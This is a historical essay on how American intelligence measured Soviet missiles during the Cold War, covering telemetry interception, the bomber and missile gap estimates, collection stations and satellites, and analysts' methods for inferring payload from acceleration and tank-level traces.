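# How the Cold War Powers Estimated Each Other's Weapons, and the SALT II Dispute over Encrypted Missile Telemetry

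## What a missile flight test reveals and who can observe it

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union let the other's inspectors near its missiles until the late 1980s. Each planned its nuclear forces around the other's weapons but could study them only from a distance, using radio signals, radar tracks, satellite photographs, the seismic waves of underground nuclear explosions, and the few figures the other government chose to declare.

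Foreign observers could learn a great deal about a missile from its flight tests. A missile under test carries instruments, and a transmitter on board radios their readings, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. Intercepting and analyzing another country's telemetry is called telemetry intelligence, or TELINT. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began encrypting some of its telemetry so that only its own engineers could read it. The United States and the Soviet Union were then negotiating SALT II, the 1979 treaty that limited their long-range nuclear forces, and some of its limits concerned properties of missiles that American analysts measured largely from telemetry. In January 1984 the administration of President Ronald Reagan included the encryption among its formal charges of Soviet treaty violations.

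### From Tyuratam to Kamchatka

Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, today's Baikonur, was a main test site for Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, land-based missiles with a range over 5,500 km). From there the missiles flew east to Kura, an impact area on the Kamchatka Peninsula, at the Pacific edge of the Soviet Union. *Cobra's Stare*, Wright's account of the American aircraft that watched these tests, gives the distance as 6,339 km. Six Soviet monitoring posts recorded the warheads as they came in. The flight took about half an hour.

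Little of the missile comes back in a state that engineers can examine, so they need its telemetry. Brandwein writes in *Telemetry Analysis*, a once-secret paper for American intelligence officers, that designers have to rely on it to observe how their components perform from the moment the last cable to the launch pad falls away. According to Bernard (2004), *The Foreign Missile and Space Telemetry Collection Story*, a history for the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, they use telemetry during the flight, for instance to decide whether to destroy a missile that has strayed off course, and study it at leisure afterward. If a missile falls 500 km short, engineers can't tell from the crater what failed, but they may be able to tell from a record of pump pressures and turbine speed.

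The transmitter sends each measurement on its own channel. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), put the usual number of channels at 40 to 60, for measurements such as trajectory, speed, acceleration, fuel consumption and warhead releases. One Soviet signal, which American listeners first recorded in 1956, had 48 channels. Soviet engineers used it on ICBMs.

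**Powered flight.** Brandwein worked through the acceleration record of a typical two-stage missile. The first stage burns for 100 seconds, the missile coasts for five, and the second stage burns for 145. Small steering engines then run for ten seconds to adjust the final speed, and at 270 seconds retrorockets pull the empty stage away from the payload. During this time the missile transmits by radio its acceleration, combustion chamber pressure, fuel and oxidizer flow, and often the liquid level in its tanks.

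An outsider can pick up telemetry only when the missile is above the horizon, because the radio frequencies used do not normally follow the curve of the Earth. Ignoring the slight bending of radio waves in air, a ground receiver at distance *d* can pick up a missile's signal only once the missile reaches a height of about *h = d²/2R*, where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. For a station 1,000 km away, that height is nearly 80 km, and the first stage may have finished burning by then. American stations in Turkey, Iran and Pakistan had this limitation. Brandwein wrote that they caught the signal before first-stage burnout only "every so often", and from the launch pad only when freak atmospheric conditions carried it along the ground.

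Satellites made telemetry much easier to collect. The U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association's *Launch and Telemetry Intercept*, a sailor's recollection of the work, reports that the United States launched its first two Rhyolite satellites in 1970 and 1973, and that from high orbit they could collect telemetry from the launch and the middle of the flight. But an outsider could learn less from even a perfect recording than the tester could. The tester has a key showing which channel carries which measurement, and a calibration for converting the raw signal into a physical quantity such as pressure or weight. Foreign analysts had to work out both themselves.

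After the engines stop, the payload coasts through space, and its position, speed and direction at that moment determine where it will land. An outside observer can therefore work out the missile's range without telemetry by tracking part of the coast with radar. On a missile with one warhead, the reentry vehicle (the shell that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere) separates from the missile. Many later missiles carried MIRVs, multiple warheads that each have their own target. A small rocket stage called the bus carries them and adjusts its course before releasing each reentry vehicle. The telemetry records the releases. Foreign radars and cameras can count the resulting objects, but analysts must then distinguish the reentry vehicles from the bus, decoys and debris.

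**Reentry.** Near the end of the flight, the warheads come within range of sensors in Alaska. The United States kept radars and listening equipment on Shemya, an island near the far end of the Aleutian chain, about 935 km from Kura. According to Bernard, a station there first recorded telemetry from a reentering Soviet ICBM on 30 January 1958. By the formula above, a ground station at that distance cannot observe a warhead below an altitude of about 70 km, so observing the last part of the descent required aircraft and ships closer to Kura.

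Robert Hopkins, who flew on the aircraft as a copilot from 1987 to 1990, describes one such night in The War Zone's *Chasing Soviet Missiles In The Cobra Ball From A Desolate Rock*. His crew was circling 40 nautical miles off Kamchatka in a Cobra Ball, a converted jet transport full of cameras and telemetry recorders, when it learned of a launch from Plesetsk, another Soviet range, which gave it 28 minutes to prepare. The pilot climbed toward 35,000 feet to put less air between the cameras and their targets. He held his altitude to within 50 feet because the crew needed the aircraft's exact position to learn much about the objects it filmed. Each object left a bright streak as it fell to the peninsula, and all of them were down in less than a minute. American crews still do this work. In 2022, two Cobra Balls went up to observe the test warheads of Russia's Sarmat missile as they descended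 to Kura, according to The War Zone's *RC-135 Jets Flew Unprecedented Mission To Spy On Russia's New ICBM*.

Some Soviet tests ended farther out, in the open Pacific, where small American warships waited. According to the sailor, the telemetry arrived in two parts. As the reentry vehicle hits the atmosphere, it heats the air around it into an electrically charged gas that blocks radio. He remembers this blackout lasting a minute or two, which is hard to reconcile with Hopkins's timing for the whole event. The signal then returned until the warhead struck the sea. Afterward the crew searched for debris with long-handled nets, but he only ever saw them recover charred Styrofoam.

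The blackout is also a problem for the tester. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the United States dealt with it by recording reentry data in capsules and retrieving the capsules afterward. This method gives the tester the full record without transmitting data that a foreign listener could intercept.

The flight itself is much harder to conceal, because a full-range missile climbs hundreds of kilometers above the Earth, where radars well outside the country can detect it, and comes down thousands of kilometers from where it started. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016) stresses that no single kind of sensor could answer the analysts' questions, and that the United States combined radar, infrared, optical and radio collection.

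All of that requires the rival to have built the sensors and put them in the right places. According to the National Security Archive's *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (2020), American intelligence missed the first Soviet ICBM tests in 1957, along with practically every other important Soviet missile advance of the period. Historians still describe the flight of 21 August 1957 differently. Bernard counts it as the first successful Soviet ICBM test, while Wright says the missile broke up near the end of its flight.

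Within nine months, American monitoring had improved. In late May, the CIA's *Soviet ICBM Test* (1958) reported a launch from Tyuratam days after it happened, with a range of 3,500 nautical miles (about 6,500 km) and an impact near Kamchatka. The agency could also date three earlier ICBM tests that year and a failure. It had detected another launch on 27 April but could not identify the vehicle.

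A tester can hide a missile's data far more easily than its flight. It can encrypt the telemetry, aim it in a narrow beam, transmit it at low power or store it in a capsule, all of which are forms of telemetry denial. Encryption is attractive because the missile flies as before and the tester's own engineers lose no data.

### What a rival wanted to measure

Bernard lists the questions American analysts asked about each Soviet missile: what engines and fuel it used, how much weight it could lift, how far it could fly, how its guidance worked, and how accurate it was. Six quantities recur in the disputes over these weapons.

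| Quantity | Meaning | Why a rival wanted to know it |
|---|---|---|
| Range | How far a missile can carry its payload | It determines which targets the missile can reach |
| Throw-weight | The weight a missile can send on toward its targets: warheads, the stage that releases them, guidance and decoys | It sets a ceiling on the number and size of the warheads |
| Warhead number | How many reentry vehicles one missile carries | With many warheads apiece, a small force can attack a large one |
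| Yield | The energy of the explosion, in kilotons or megatons of TNT | It determines how far from the blast a target is destroyed |
| Accuracy | Measured as circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half the warheads should land; smaller is more accurate | Hitting a city takes little accuracy, hitting a missile silo a great deal |
| Silo hardness | The blast pressure that an underground launch tube can withstand | It determines how near a warhead must land to destroy the missile inside |

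Only half the shots land within the CEP. If the misses scatter evenly around the target in a bell-shaped pattern, about 94 percent of shots land within twice that distance.

A flight test reveals little about some of these. Radar gives the range and helps with the warhead count. Telemetry matters most for estimating throw-weight. Accuracy is hard to estimate because an outsider may see exactly where a warhead fell without knowing where the crew aimed it. A missile test doesn't reveal yield or silo hardness, so analysts estimated yield from nuclear explosions and hardness from photographs of silo construction. Accuracy, yield and hardness together give the probability that one warhead destroys one silo. The fear of counterforce, an attack on the other side's nuclear weapons and above all its missiles in hardened silos, depended on that probability.

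### How many, how good, and what for

Disputes over these weapons often conflated three questions: how many there were, how well they performed, and what the other side meant to do with them. Each question depends on a different kind of evidence.

Analysts counted missiles chiefly from photographs, which was fairly reliable once satellites could find launch sites and silos. The Federation of American Scientists said that most of the important SALT limits, including those on missile and warhead numbers, could be checked without telemetry. But analysts have to infer a missile's performance from partial measurements, so their estimates have a margin of error, and two competent teams can reach different results.

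Observing a military system may not reveal what it is for. In the early 1980s, a dispute arose over the purpose of a large Soviet radar at Abalakova in Siberia. The ABM Treaty of 1972, which restricted defenses against missiles, allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of the country and facing outward, but it exempted radars that track objects in space. Abalakova was about 750 km from the nearest border. The Soviet government said the radar would track satellites, some Western analysts thought it was part of a missile defense, and the Federation of American Scientists argued that it was there to help attack satellites. They all agreed on where the radar stood, so a sharper photograph would not have settled the dispute. Similarly, a missile accurate enough to destroy silos would suit either a surprise first strike or retaliation against military targets, and its CEP would be the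 same in both cases.

The American government gave its agreed answer to such questions in the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a written judgment in the name of all its intelligence agencies. An agency that disagreed could record its dissent in the text or in a footnote. Smith, in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, a retrospective on the agency's work, found no disagreement in the 1959 estimate of Soviet missiles, but open argument by October 1964 over both the capabilities of Soviet ICBMs and the number of sites. He attributes this mainly to the agencies having more data, and so more room to interpret them differently. That is plausible, and it means that unanimity in an early estimate may reflect thin evidence. But the agencies also had interests of their own. Smith describes a long struggle in the early 1950s in which the armed services tried to keep the CIA from assessing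 Soviet weapons.

Arms control treaties also distinguish monitoring, the collection and analysis of evidence about what the other side is doing, from verification, the political judgment of whether that evidence shows compliance. The SALT agreements left monitoring to "national technical means", their term for a country's own satellites, radars and listening systems. Bernard suspects that the drafters left the phrase vague on purpose. SALT II allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry except "whenever such denial impedes verification". Monitoring could establish roughly how much of a signal the Soviet Union had encrypted, and by 1984 published reports ranged from 30 to 98 percent. Whether the encryption impeded verification depended on which channels the Americans needed, and the negotiators had never agreed on a list.

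## 1955 to 1964: The bomber gap, the missile gap and the American listening network

Twice between 1955 and 1961, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental weapons, first bombers and then missiles. Both times, it had only a fraction of that number by the forecast date. The public called the feared Soviet leads the bomber gap and the missile gap. The agencies had seen very few of either weapon and estimated the rest from what Soviet factories could make and what the agencies supposed Soviet planners wanted.

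### The bomber gap

The Soviet Union displayed its new heavy jet bomber, which NATO called the Bison, at air shows in Moscow in 1955. According to the usual account, ten of them flew past the reviewing stand that July, turned around out of sight, and returned with eight more, so Western observers counted 28. If so, the trick only partly explains why American agencies, from 1955 to 1957, projected 700 to 800 bombers, since even 28 real ones would have been far fewer.

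*Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history by the former CIA estimator Garthoff, attributes the error to thin information about Soviet aviation and wrong assumptions about what the Soviet military would require. The Air Force supplied the projections, and the CIA at first accepted them. The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 fitted out as tankers. The forecast for all tankers was even further off. Although the Soviet air force had no experience of refueling in flight, the agencies expected in 1954 that it would have 850 tankers by 1959, enough to give many medium bombers the range to reach America. It acquired about 70.

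President Dwight Eisenhower had approved the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, in 1954, partly to find and photograph bomber bases. He rationed its flights because they were provocative. Four crossed the western Soviet Union between 4 and 10 July 1956, according to the National Security Archive, and he refused any more until November. Because bomber factories are large and stay in one place, even a few good photographs were useful. CIA analysts used them to study Soviet aircraft plants in detail, and by 1958, with the help of other technical intelligence, they had shown that fears of a bomber gap were exaggerated.

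Garthoff notes that from 1954 to 1957 the agencies underestimated the Soviet force of medium bombers. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, a National Intelligence Estimate from June 1961, listed about 1,000 medium bombers and tankers in the Soviet long-range air force and only about 150 heavy ones. Soviet planners had invested mainly in aircraft that could reach Europe and Asia. The analysts had estimated how many heavy bombers the Soviet Union could build and would need for a war with America, and had assumed that it planned to build that many.

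### The missile gap

The first forecasts of the Soviet ICBM were good. Between October 1954 and March 1957 the agencies expected it to reach "initial operational capability", meaning about ten missiles ready to fire with trained crews, in 1960 or 1961. Garthoff dates the first deployment to 1961, with fewer than ten launchers. After the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October, the agencies moved the expected date up to 1958 or 1959, in what Garthoff calls a "somewhat panicked reaction". In December 1957 they forecast 100 deployed ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, but the Soviet Union had four deployed in 1961.

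By 1960 the U.S. intelligence agencies had much more test data but still had not seen a deployed missile. *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, their estimate for that year, counted 25 firings to ranges of 3,500 nautical miles (6,500 km) or more and judged the program "orderly" rather than a crash effort. The agencies had searched all their evidence again and found nothing that established a production rate or identified an operational unit or launch site away from the test range. They still believed that Soviet factories were producing ICBMs in series, because of the time that had passed since the first test, the general success of the tests and the faster pace of firing since early 1959. They added that this lent credibility to Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's claim that series production was beginning. But their reasons all concerned the test program, and Khrushchev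 had every motive to exaggerate. The Navy's intelligence chief objected that the agencies knew too little to say that any missiles were operational before mid-1960.

But Khrushchev did not always inflate his figures. In January 1960 he declared that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 men, while the American estimate at the time was 4,325,000. Garthoff lists Soviet manpower in the late 1950s among the agencies' overestimates, so Khrushchev's figure was probably closer.

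The sharpest dispute concerned a pause of many months in Soviet ICBM testing during 1958 and 1959. Air Force intelligence concluded that the missile had no problems left and that the Soviet Union was already deploying it. The CIA, Army and Navy thought Soviet engineers had run into trouble. In June 1961 the agencies accepted that the test record alone could not settle the matter, since it was compatible with either a steady buildup or almost no deployment.

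In June 1961, American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers. They believed they had reasonably good evidence for two to four bases, each with several launchers. Because they had searched only part of the country, they assumed they had missed most of the bases and put the total at 10 to 15. They thought a typical base had four to six launchers, which gives a total of 40 to 90, close to their published range. For later years they added another 50 to 100 launchers annually, a rate they considered practicable for building and activating sites.

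The State Department, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force all rejected the result, so the agencies no longer had the unanimity that Smith found in the 1959 missile estimate.

| Forecast of June 1961 (operational ICBM launchers) | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 | Mid-1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 200–400 |
| State Department | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 | – |
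| Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| Air Force | at least 120 | about 300 | about 550 | about 850 |
| Actual, according to Garthoff | 4 | – | – | 209 |

The Air Force's intelligence chief started from Soviet intentions. He held that Soviet leaders wanted to eliminate the United States as an obstacle to a Communist world and needed clear military superiority to do it. He also cited Soviet secrecy, and the large areas nobody had searched, as reasons for a higher estimate. Everyone agreed that the missile was enormous, depended on railways, did not suit hardened sites and could not hold its fuel for long. The Army and Navy therefore expected the buildup to depend on when the Soviet Union had a missile that was easier to deploy.

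Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that they were right. The missile was so large that its launch sites needed a rail spur and a good deal of fixed equipment, so photo interpreters knew what to look for and roughly where. Once they had searched enough of the likely areas without finding sites, the absence was strong evidence that few missiles had been deployed. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful of the first ICBMs and wait for a better one. Analysts now also saw the long pause in testing as a sign of unsolved problems.

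The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether*, an article based on Bernard's declassified history, credits telemetry with a major part in ending the missile gap controversy. Intercepted signals pointed to a Soviet program still in development and moving at a measured pace, and material from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, agreed. The credit seems fair as to the pace. But the agencies had recognized that pace by 1960 and kept overestimating the number of missiles for another year, because telemetry from a test missile does not show how many others exist.

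The agencies repeated their bomber mistake in a subtler form when they estimated missiles. In June 1961 they thought that one large plant could have built 200 to 300 missiles by then, and they wrote that the Soviet Union had not used all its capacity. But they still projected a steady program at a practicable rate, when the Soviet government had chosen to hold back. The longer forecast was more accurate. Soviet deployment leveled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965, just inside the main estimate for mid-1964 and comfortably inside the Army and Navy's. Deployment reached the Air Force's 1966 figure of 1,450 only in 1971.

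According to Garthoff, estimators leaned toward the worst plausible case because an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only lead the United States to build more weapons than it needed. He adds that they almost never considered that Soviet programs might partly be a response to American ones. If they were, building extra American weapons could increase the Soviet threat.

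### Who could hear what

In the mid-1950s the United States was poorly equipped to observe missiles in flight. NSA's *The Soviet Land-Based Ballistic Missile Program, 1945-1972* (1973), an internal history, explains that after the war American listeners had specialized in communications in the high-frequency radio band and below, while missiles sent telemetry at higher frequencies. A separate effort to collect electronic signals concentrated on radars. NSA did not officially take up telemetry until 1958.

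Accounts differ on when collection began. The National Security Archive says the available evidence points to 1958. Bernard's 2004 history, as The Space Review reports it, lists 18 intercepts from shorter-range missiles and vertical test rockets in 1956 and 71 in 1959. It dates the first ICBM intercepts, four of them, to 1958. Bernard had access to the agency's files, so his earlier date is more likely.

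Until then analysts relied on radar and intercepted communications. In 1955 the Air Force put a radar at Diyarbakir in southeastern Turkey to watch Kapustin Yar, the range on the lower Volga where the Soviet Union tested its shorter-range missiles. The radar tracked missiles from launch or soon after, which gave their trajectory and range. It had tracked more than 500 launches by March 1964. In May 1957 it followed two vehicles that each dropped a first stage about 50 nautical miles (93 km) out, the first two-stage launches that American analysts knew of. But it provided no information on Tyuratam, the ICBM range, where intercepted communications were the main source. These revealed construction there and on Kamchatka in 1955, and later practice countdowns and the transport flights that came before a launch. When a U-2 pilot went looking for Tyuratam on 5 August 1957, the planners still did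 not know exactly where it was, and he got only slanting views of it.

**The start of the flight.** From 1956 to 1958 only three ground stations recorded useful Soviet telemetry, at Sinop, Samsun and Trabzon on Turkey's Black Sea coast. The CIA added a station in Iran in 1958, and another American station began work in Pakistan in 1962. All of them had to wait for the missile to clear the horizon. An aircraft does better than a ground station, because it adds the distance to its own horizon. With *d* and *R* as in the formula for ground stations, an aircraft at altitude *a* can hear the missile from a height of

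*h = (d − √(2Ra))² / 2R*

A U-2 cruised at about 21 km, where the horizon is 517 km away, so it could pick up signals from a missile 1,000 km away once the missile had climbed to 18 km. For a ground station at the same distance, the missile had to reach nearly 80 km. In 1959 a U-2 on the Soviet-Iranian border recorded the first stage of an ICBM in flight. The modified B-47 bombers that collected missile signals more regularly could not pick up the first stage of launches from Tyuratam.

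Most of the equipment for watching warheads arrive was on or near Shemya. A missile coasting at an altitude of 1,000 km rises above Shemya's horizon while still more than 3,000 km away, so equipment on the island could cover the later part of the coast and the descent to about 70 km. In 1967 the NSA installed HARDBALL there, a telemetry receiving system with four large horn antennas under a weatherproof dome. It could follow a missile or satellite automatically, and its operators taped the signals and sent them back for analysis. In 1977 the island also got Cobra Dane, a much larger system that used radar to track the warheads and the objects released with them.

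Aircraft and ships also monitored Soviet missile tests. From 1961 the Navy flew EA-3B jets, equipped with antennas, cameras and radar receivers, from Shemya toward Kamchatka under the name SEABRINE. Navy crews flew the jets, but Army specialists ran the telemetry equipment because the Army was then responsible for intelligence on foreign ground-launched missiles, Bernard writes. Two large ships that had served on American test ranges, the *Arnold* and the *Vandenberg*, went out several times a year when the United States expected ICBM tests. They took radar and telemetry readings off Kamchatka or in the open Pacific. The *Observation Island*, which carried a precision tracking radar called Cobra Judy, began the same work in 1982 and stayed in service until 2014.

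Planes and ships were useful only if they were in position before a test. According to Bernard, the Defense Department set up a joint center in 1964, staffed by the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, to warn all the collectors when one was approaching. The Space Review says the NSA formed its own center in 1964 and the joint one followed in 1965. The joint center was called the Defense Special Missile and Astronautics Center (DEF/SMAC, later DEFSMAC). It received information from every kind of source, alerted stations, ships and aircraft, and sent out a first assessment of what had flown. It recorded 174 Soviet missile launches in 1964, 48 of them ICBMs or submarine missiles. By 1978 the total was 1,045, with 108 in those two classes.

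**Listening from orbit.** Ground stations also depended on their host countries. Pakistan did not renew the lease on the Peshawar site when it ran out in 1968, and Turkey suspended American operations for three years from 1975 after Washington imposed an arms embargo. Satellites needed no host country. The first attempts, four small PUNDIT satellites that the United States launched between 1963 and 1965, collected little telemetry. One never reached orbit, and the rest passed quickly over their targets and picked up a confusing mix of other signals. The SAVANT satellites of 1967 and 1969 had filters to pick out the right signals and did better. The Rhyolite satellites of the 1970s flew high enough to listen almost continuously, even to missiles still on the launch pad, which no ground station across the border could pick up.

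Another high-flying series, Jumpseat, stayed officially secret until 28 January 2026, when the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, announced its existence. The NRO's *Declassifying JUMPSEAT* (2026) lists eight launches between 1971 and 1987. The satellites flew elongated orbits that rose to about 40,000 km over the far north and kept the Soviet Union in view for hours at a time. Their tasks very probably included collecting missile telemetry. The NRO's statement, quoted in Wall's *US government declassifies Cold War-era 'JUMPSEAT' spy satellites* (2026), says that Jumpseat collected "foreign instrumentation intelligence", the current official term for what analysts used to call telemetry intelligence. The term also covers signals from other equipment, however, and the NRO has not said which Soviet missiles Jumpseat monitored or how much it intercepted.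 The Space Review's *High Jump* (2026) traces the program's origin to a different target, the radars of Soviet missile defenses. The satellites also carried an infrared sensor that could detect warheads as they reentered the atmosphere.

None of these systems could observe a missile inside a factory, and until the high satellites arrived they could learn little from a missile that never left its pad. In October 1960 the Soviet government announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of its missile forces, had died in an air crash. The CIA had no evidence of a crash. The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion* describes how the CIA tried to work out what had happened. The agency had signs, probably from intercepted communications, of a long, failed attempt to launch an ICBM at Tyuratam on 23 and 24 October, and some other sensor had detected a possible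 explosion near the Aral Sea. The following week, more aircraft than ever before flew between the range and Dnepropetrovsk, a city with a large missile factory. An informant reported an order for 60 or 70 aluminum caskets. After the failed attempt, the Soviet Union did not try to launch another ICBM from Tyuratam for twelve weeks.

The CIA concluded from this in a 1965 report that a new missile had probably exploded while people were near the pad. In a footnote, it identified the missile as the first SS-7, which Russian records later confirmed. By 1965 the SS-7 was the most widely deployed Soviet ICBM. It belonged to the second generation of ICBMs, which Soviet leaders had been waiting for during the missile gap.

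## The 1960s: How analysts reconstructed a missile from its telemetry

In the early 1960s, American stations regularly recorded telemetry from Soviet missiles, but good recordings of ICBMs were scarce. The Space Review reports 15 ICBM intercepts for 1959 and quotes an NSA analyst of that decade who thought "one good intercept is worth five million dollars". Even in 1969, according to an internal study that Smith cites, only 1 percent of intercepted electronic signals concerned the performance of Soviet missiles.

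The raw data were also "noisy, degraded, incomplete, and imperfectly instrumented", according to an NSA researcher whom Bernard quotes. In the fall of 1964, Brandwein explained in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's classified journal, how analysts used such data to estimate a missile's weight, thrust and payload. He concentrated on how to interpret the recordings without the tester's key and calibrations, and left the problem of picking up a missile's signals before it cleared the horizon to the people who ran the listening stations.

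### Matching channels to measurements

Analysts began with what any missile designer needs to know. Every test requires measurements of acceleration and combustion chamber pressure. If the engine burns liquid propellants (a fuel and an oxidizer, which supplies the oxygen) and uses turbine-driven pumps, its designers will probably also measure the pressure on both sides of each pump, the turbine speed, and the flow of each liquid. American missiles carried the same instruments, so analysts knew roughly what each trace should look like. Among the common shapes Bernard describes, a flat line might be the level in a full tank, a sudden step a heater switching on, and a steady slope a battery running down.

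Acceleration has a more distinctive shape. If thrust is constant, a missile accelerates faster and faster as it burns propellant and gets lighter. Let *F* be the thrust, *W* the weight at ignition of the stage and everything above it, and *w* the weight of propellant burned per second. After *t* seconds the weight is *W − wt*, so the acceleration, in multiples of Earth's gravity (g), is

*a = F / (W − wt)*

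Dividing the top and bottom by *w* and rearranging gives the equation in Brandwein's paper:

*a(K₁ − t) = K₂*, where *K₁ = W/w* and *K₂ = F/w*

*K₁* is the time the stage would take to burn away its entire initial weight if all of it were propellant. *K₂* is the specific impulse, the thrust obtained from each unit of propellant flow, measured in seconds. It depends mainly on the chemical energy of the propellants.

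An analyst could test a candidate trace by plotting *1/a* against time. If the trace is a true acceleration record, the equation makes this plot a straight line that reaches zero at *t = K₁*. The line stays straight even if the scale is unknown, because the scale multiplies every reading by the same factor. The analyst must still know where zero is on the chart, and can find it while the missile coasts with its engines off, when an accelerometer reads almost nothing.

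Once analysts had found the acceleration trace, they could look for the chamber pressure. Thrust is proportional to this pressure, so small irregularities in the burn appear in both traces at the same moments. Acceleration also climbs as the missile gets lighter, but pressure does not, so a trace with the same small bumps and no climb was a plausible candidate for the chamber pressure.

Engine shutdown helped analysts identify several other channels. Pressures in the propellant lines fall to zero in well under a second, while the heavy turbine takes four to eight seconds to spin down. Brandwein considered it very important for a recording to include such a transition. The last burn ends high above the ground, where distant stations were most likely to pick up the signal.

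With even a few identifications, analysts could compare the flight with earlier ones and judge whether it belonged to a known series or was testing something new. They could usually also tell whether the missile burned liquid or solid propellant, how many stages it had, and roughly what fraction of its weight was payload.

### A limit on the payload

In Brandwein's example of a typical two-stage missile, the second stage ignites at 105 seconds and shuts down at 250. The acceleration curve is still rising when the engine stops. An analyst can extend the curve as though the engine kept burning at the same rate, and find that it would reach infinity at 308 seconds, when the missile's weight would fall to zero.

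Because the stage burns propellant at a steady rate, its weights are proportional to times. It burned for 145 seconds, from 105 to 250. What remained at shutdown would have lasted another 58 seconds, from 250 to 308. So the ratio of the burnout weight to the propellant burned is

*58 / 145 = 0.4*

*K₁*, measured from ignition, is 203 seconds, and the weight at ignition was 1.4 times the weight of the propellant.

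An uncalibrated trace is enough for this result because only the ratio of the two accelerations matters. The acceleration at burnout is 203/58, or 3.5, times the acceleration at ignition, so the burnout ratio is 1/(3.5 − 1), or 0.40. If an analyst misread the 3.5 by 5 percent, the result would be about 0.37 or 0.43.

The burnout weight is the payload plus the empty stage, which is mostly tanks, so the payload must weigh less than 0.4 times the propellant. How much less depends on the weight of the empty stage, which the acceleration curve does not show. Once analysts had established the weight of the second stage, they could repeat the procedure for the first stage, which has to lift the loaded second stage. But they needed a recording from before first-stage burnout, which they seldom had.

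The 0.4 also doesn't indicate the missile's size, because a small missile and one ten times heavier could produce exactly the same curve. In another paper, *The SS-8 Controversy*, Brandwein compared the problem to studying a car only through the dials on its dashboard. An engineer could tell that the car had an internal combustion engine and not a steam engine, but would find it very hard to decide whether the engine belonged in a Volkswagen or a Cadillac.

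### Calibrating the instruments

Analysts needed at least some readings in physical units to convert ratios to weights. Brandwein reported success with the accelerometer and a type of liquid-level sensor.

Analysts could calibrate an accelerometer most easily by recording its signal before launch. While a missile stands on the pad, its accelerometer reads exactly 1 g because the pad is pushing up against gravity. An analyst who knows how far the trace moves for 1 g can convert every later reading into an acceleration. But the listening stations very rarely picked up a missile on its pad.

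The other method was to reconstruct the powered flight, usually on a computer, from outside evidence. Analysts combined the probable launch site, the times of staging and burnout, the missile's position and speed at burnout, its drag, the way it pitched over toward the target, and the difference in thrust between sea level and a vacuum. They then looked for the acceleration scale that made the telemetry fit that flight.

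A simplified version shows why this works. Ignoring gravity and drag, the speed that a stage gains is

*Δv = 9.81 × K₂ × ln(W / burnout weight)*

with speed in meters per second. In Brandwein's example the weight ratio is 3.5, and its natural logarithm is 1.25. Suppose that radar tracking and the timing of the flight show that the second stage added 3.4 km per second. Then *K₂* is about 277 seconds. Since *a(K₁ − t) = K₂*, the acceleration at burnout must have been 277/58, or 4.8 g, and that one value sets the scale for the whole trace. The speed has to come from somewhere other than telemetry, so an error in the assumed trajectory carries over into the scale.

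The level sensor produced a trace with a series of humps as the liquid dropped past it. Analysts calibrated it after they had learned the length of one missile's tank from other evidence. If eight humps took a fifth of the burn, for example, they represented a fifth of the tank's length. Analysts could then measure the tanks of any other Soviet missile that carried the same sensor, as long as Soviet engineers had not changed the spacing.

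### From ratios to kilograms

Brandwein thought that vibrations and other timed events held the most promise for finding a missile's size. Traces of the liquid level sometimes showed a slow, faint oscillation, because the propellant was sloshing in its tank. When the liquid is more than one tank diameter deep, the rate of sloshing depends only on the acceleration and the diameter. The standard formula for waves in an upright cylinder gives

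*D ≈ 0.093 aT²*

where *D* is the diameter in meters, *a* the acceleration in meters per second squared, and *T* the time between waves in seconds. This is one reason that calibrating the accelerometer mattered so much. An analyst cannot work out the diameter without *a* in real units.

The way a tank drains shows its shape. The level falls steadily while the liquid is in the straight part of the tank, then faster as the bottom narrows. The curve of this faster fall indicates whether the bottom is a cone, a hemisphere or something else. The time each part takes to empty gives the ratio of the tank's length to its diameter. If the bottom is a hemisphere, the length of the straight part is *D/3* multiplied by the ratio of its draining time to the bottom's.

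Comparing how fast the fuel and oxidizer levels drop helps to identify the propellants. If the tanks are equally wide and one level drops twice as fast as the other, the engine is burning two volumes of one liquid for each volume of the other. Liquid oxygen burns efficiently with common fuels at ratios below about 1.6 to 1, so a ratio of 2 to 1 suggests nitric acid as the oxidizer. The specific impulse provides a check, because it varies with the propellants.

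Brandwein did not carry his example through to actual weights. The table continues it with hypothetical readings for the second stage.

| Reading | Inference |
|---|---|
| Sloshing every 1.2 seconds at 1.5 g | The oxidizer tank is about 2 m wide |
| Oxidizer level falls steadily for 116 seconds, then faster for 29, as in a hemisphere | The straight part is 2.7 m long, and the tank holds 10.5 m³ |
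| Oxidizer level falls twice as fast as fuel level | The oxidizer is probably nitric acid, and the fuel fills about 5.2 m³ |
| Typical densities of 1.5 and 0.8 tonnes per m³ | The stage burns about 20 tonnes of propellant, or 137 kg per second |
| *K₁* × flow = 203 × 137 | The stage and its payload weigh about 28 tonnes at ignition |
| *K₂* × flow = 277 × 137 | The thrust is about 38 tonnes |
| 0.4 × 20 tonnes | The burnout weight is about 8 tonnes |

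If the empty stage weighs 10 percent as much as its propellant, it accounts for 2 of those 8 tonnes and the payload for 6. If it weighs 15 percent as much, the payload is 5 tonnes. So the estimate of the payload, the figure that mattered most to American planners, still depends partly on a guess about how heavy Soviet factories made the propellant tanks.

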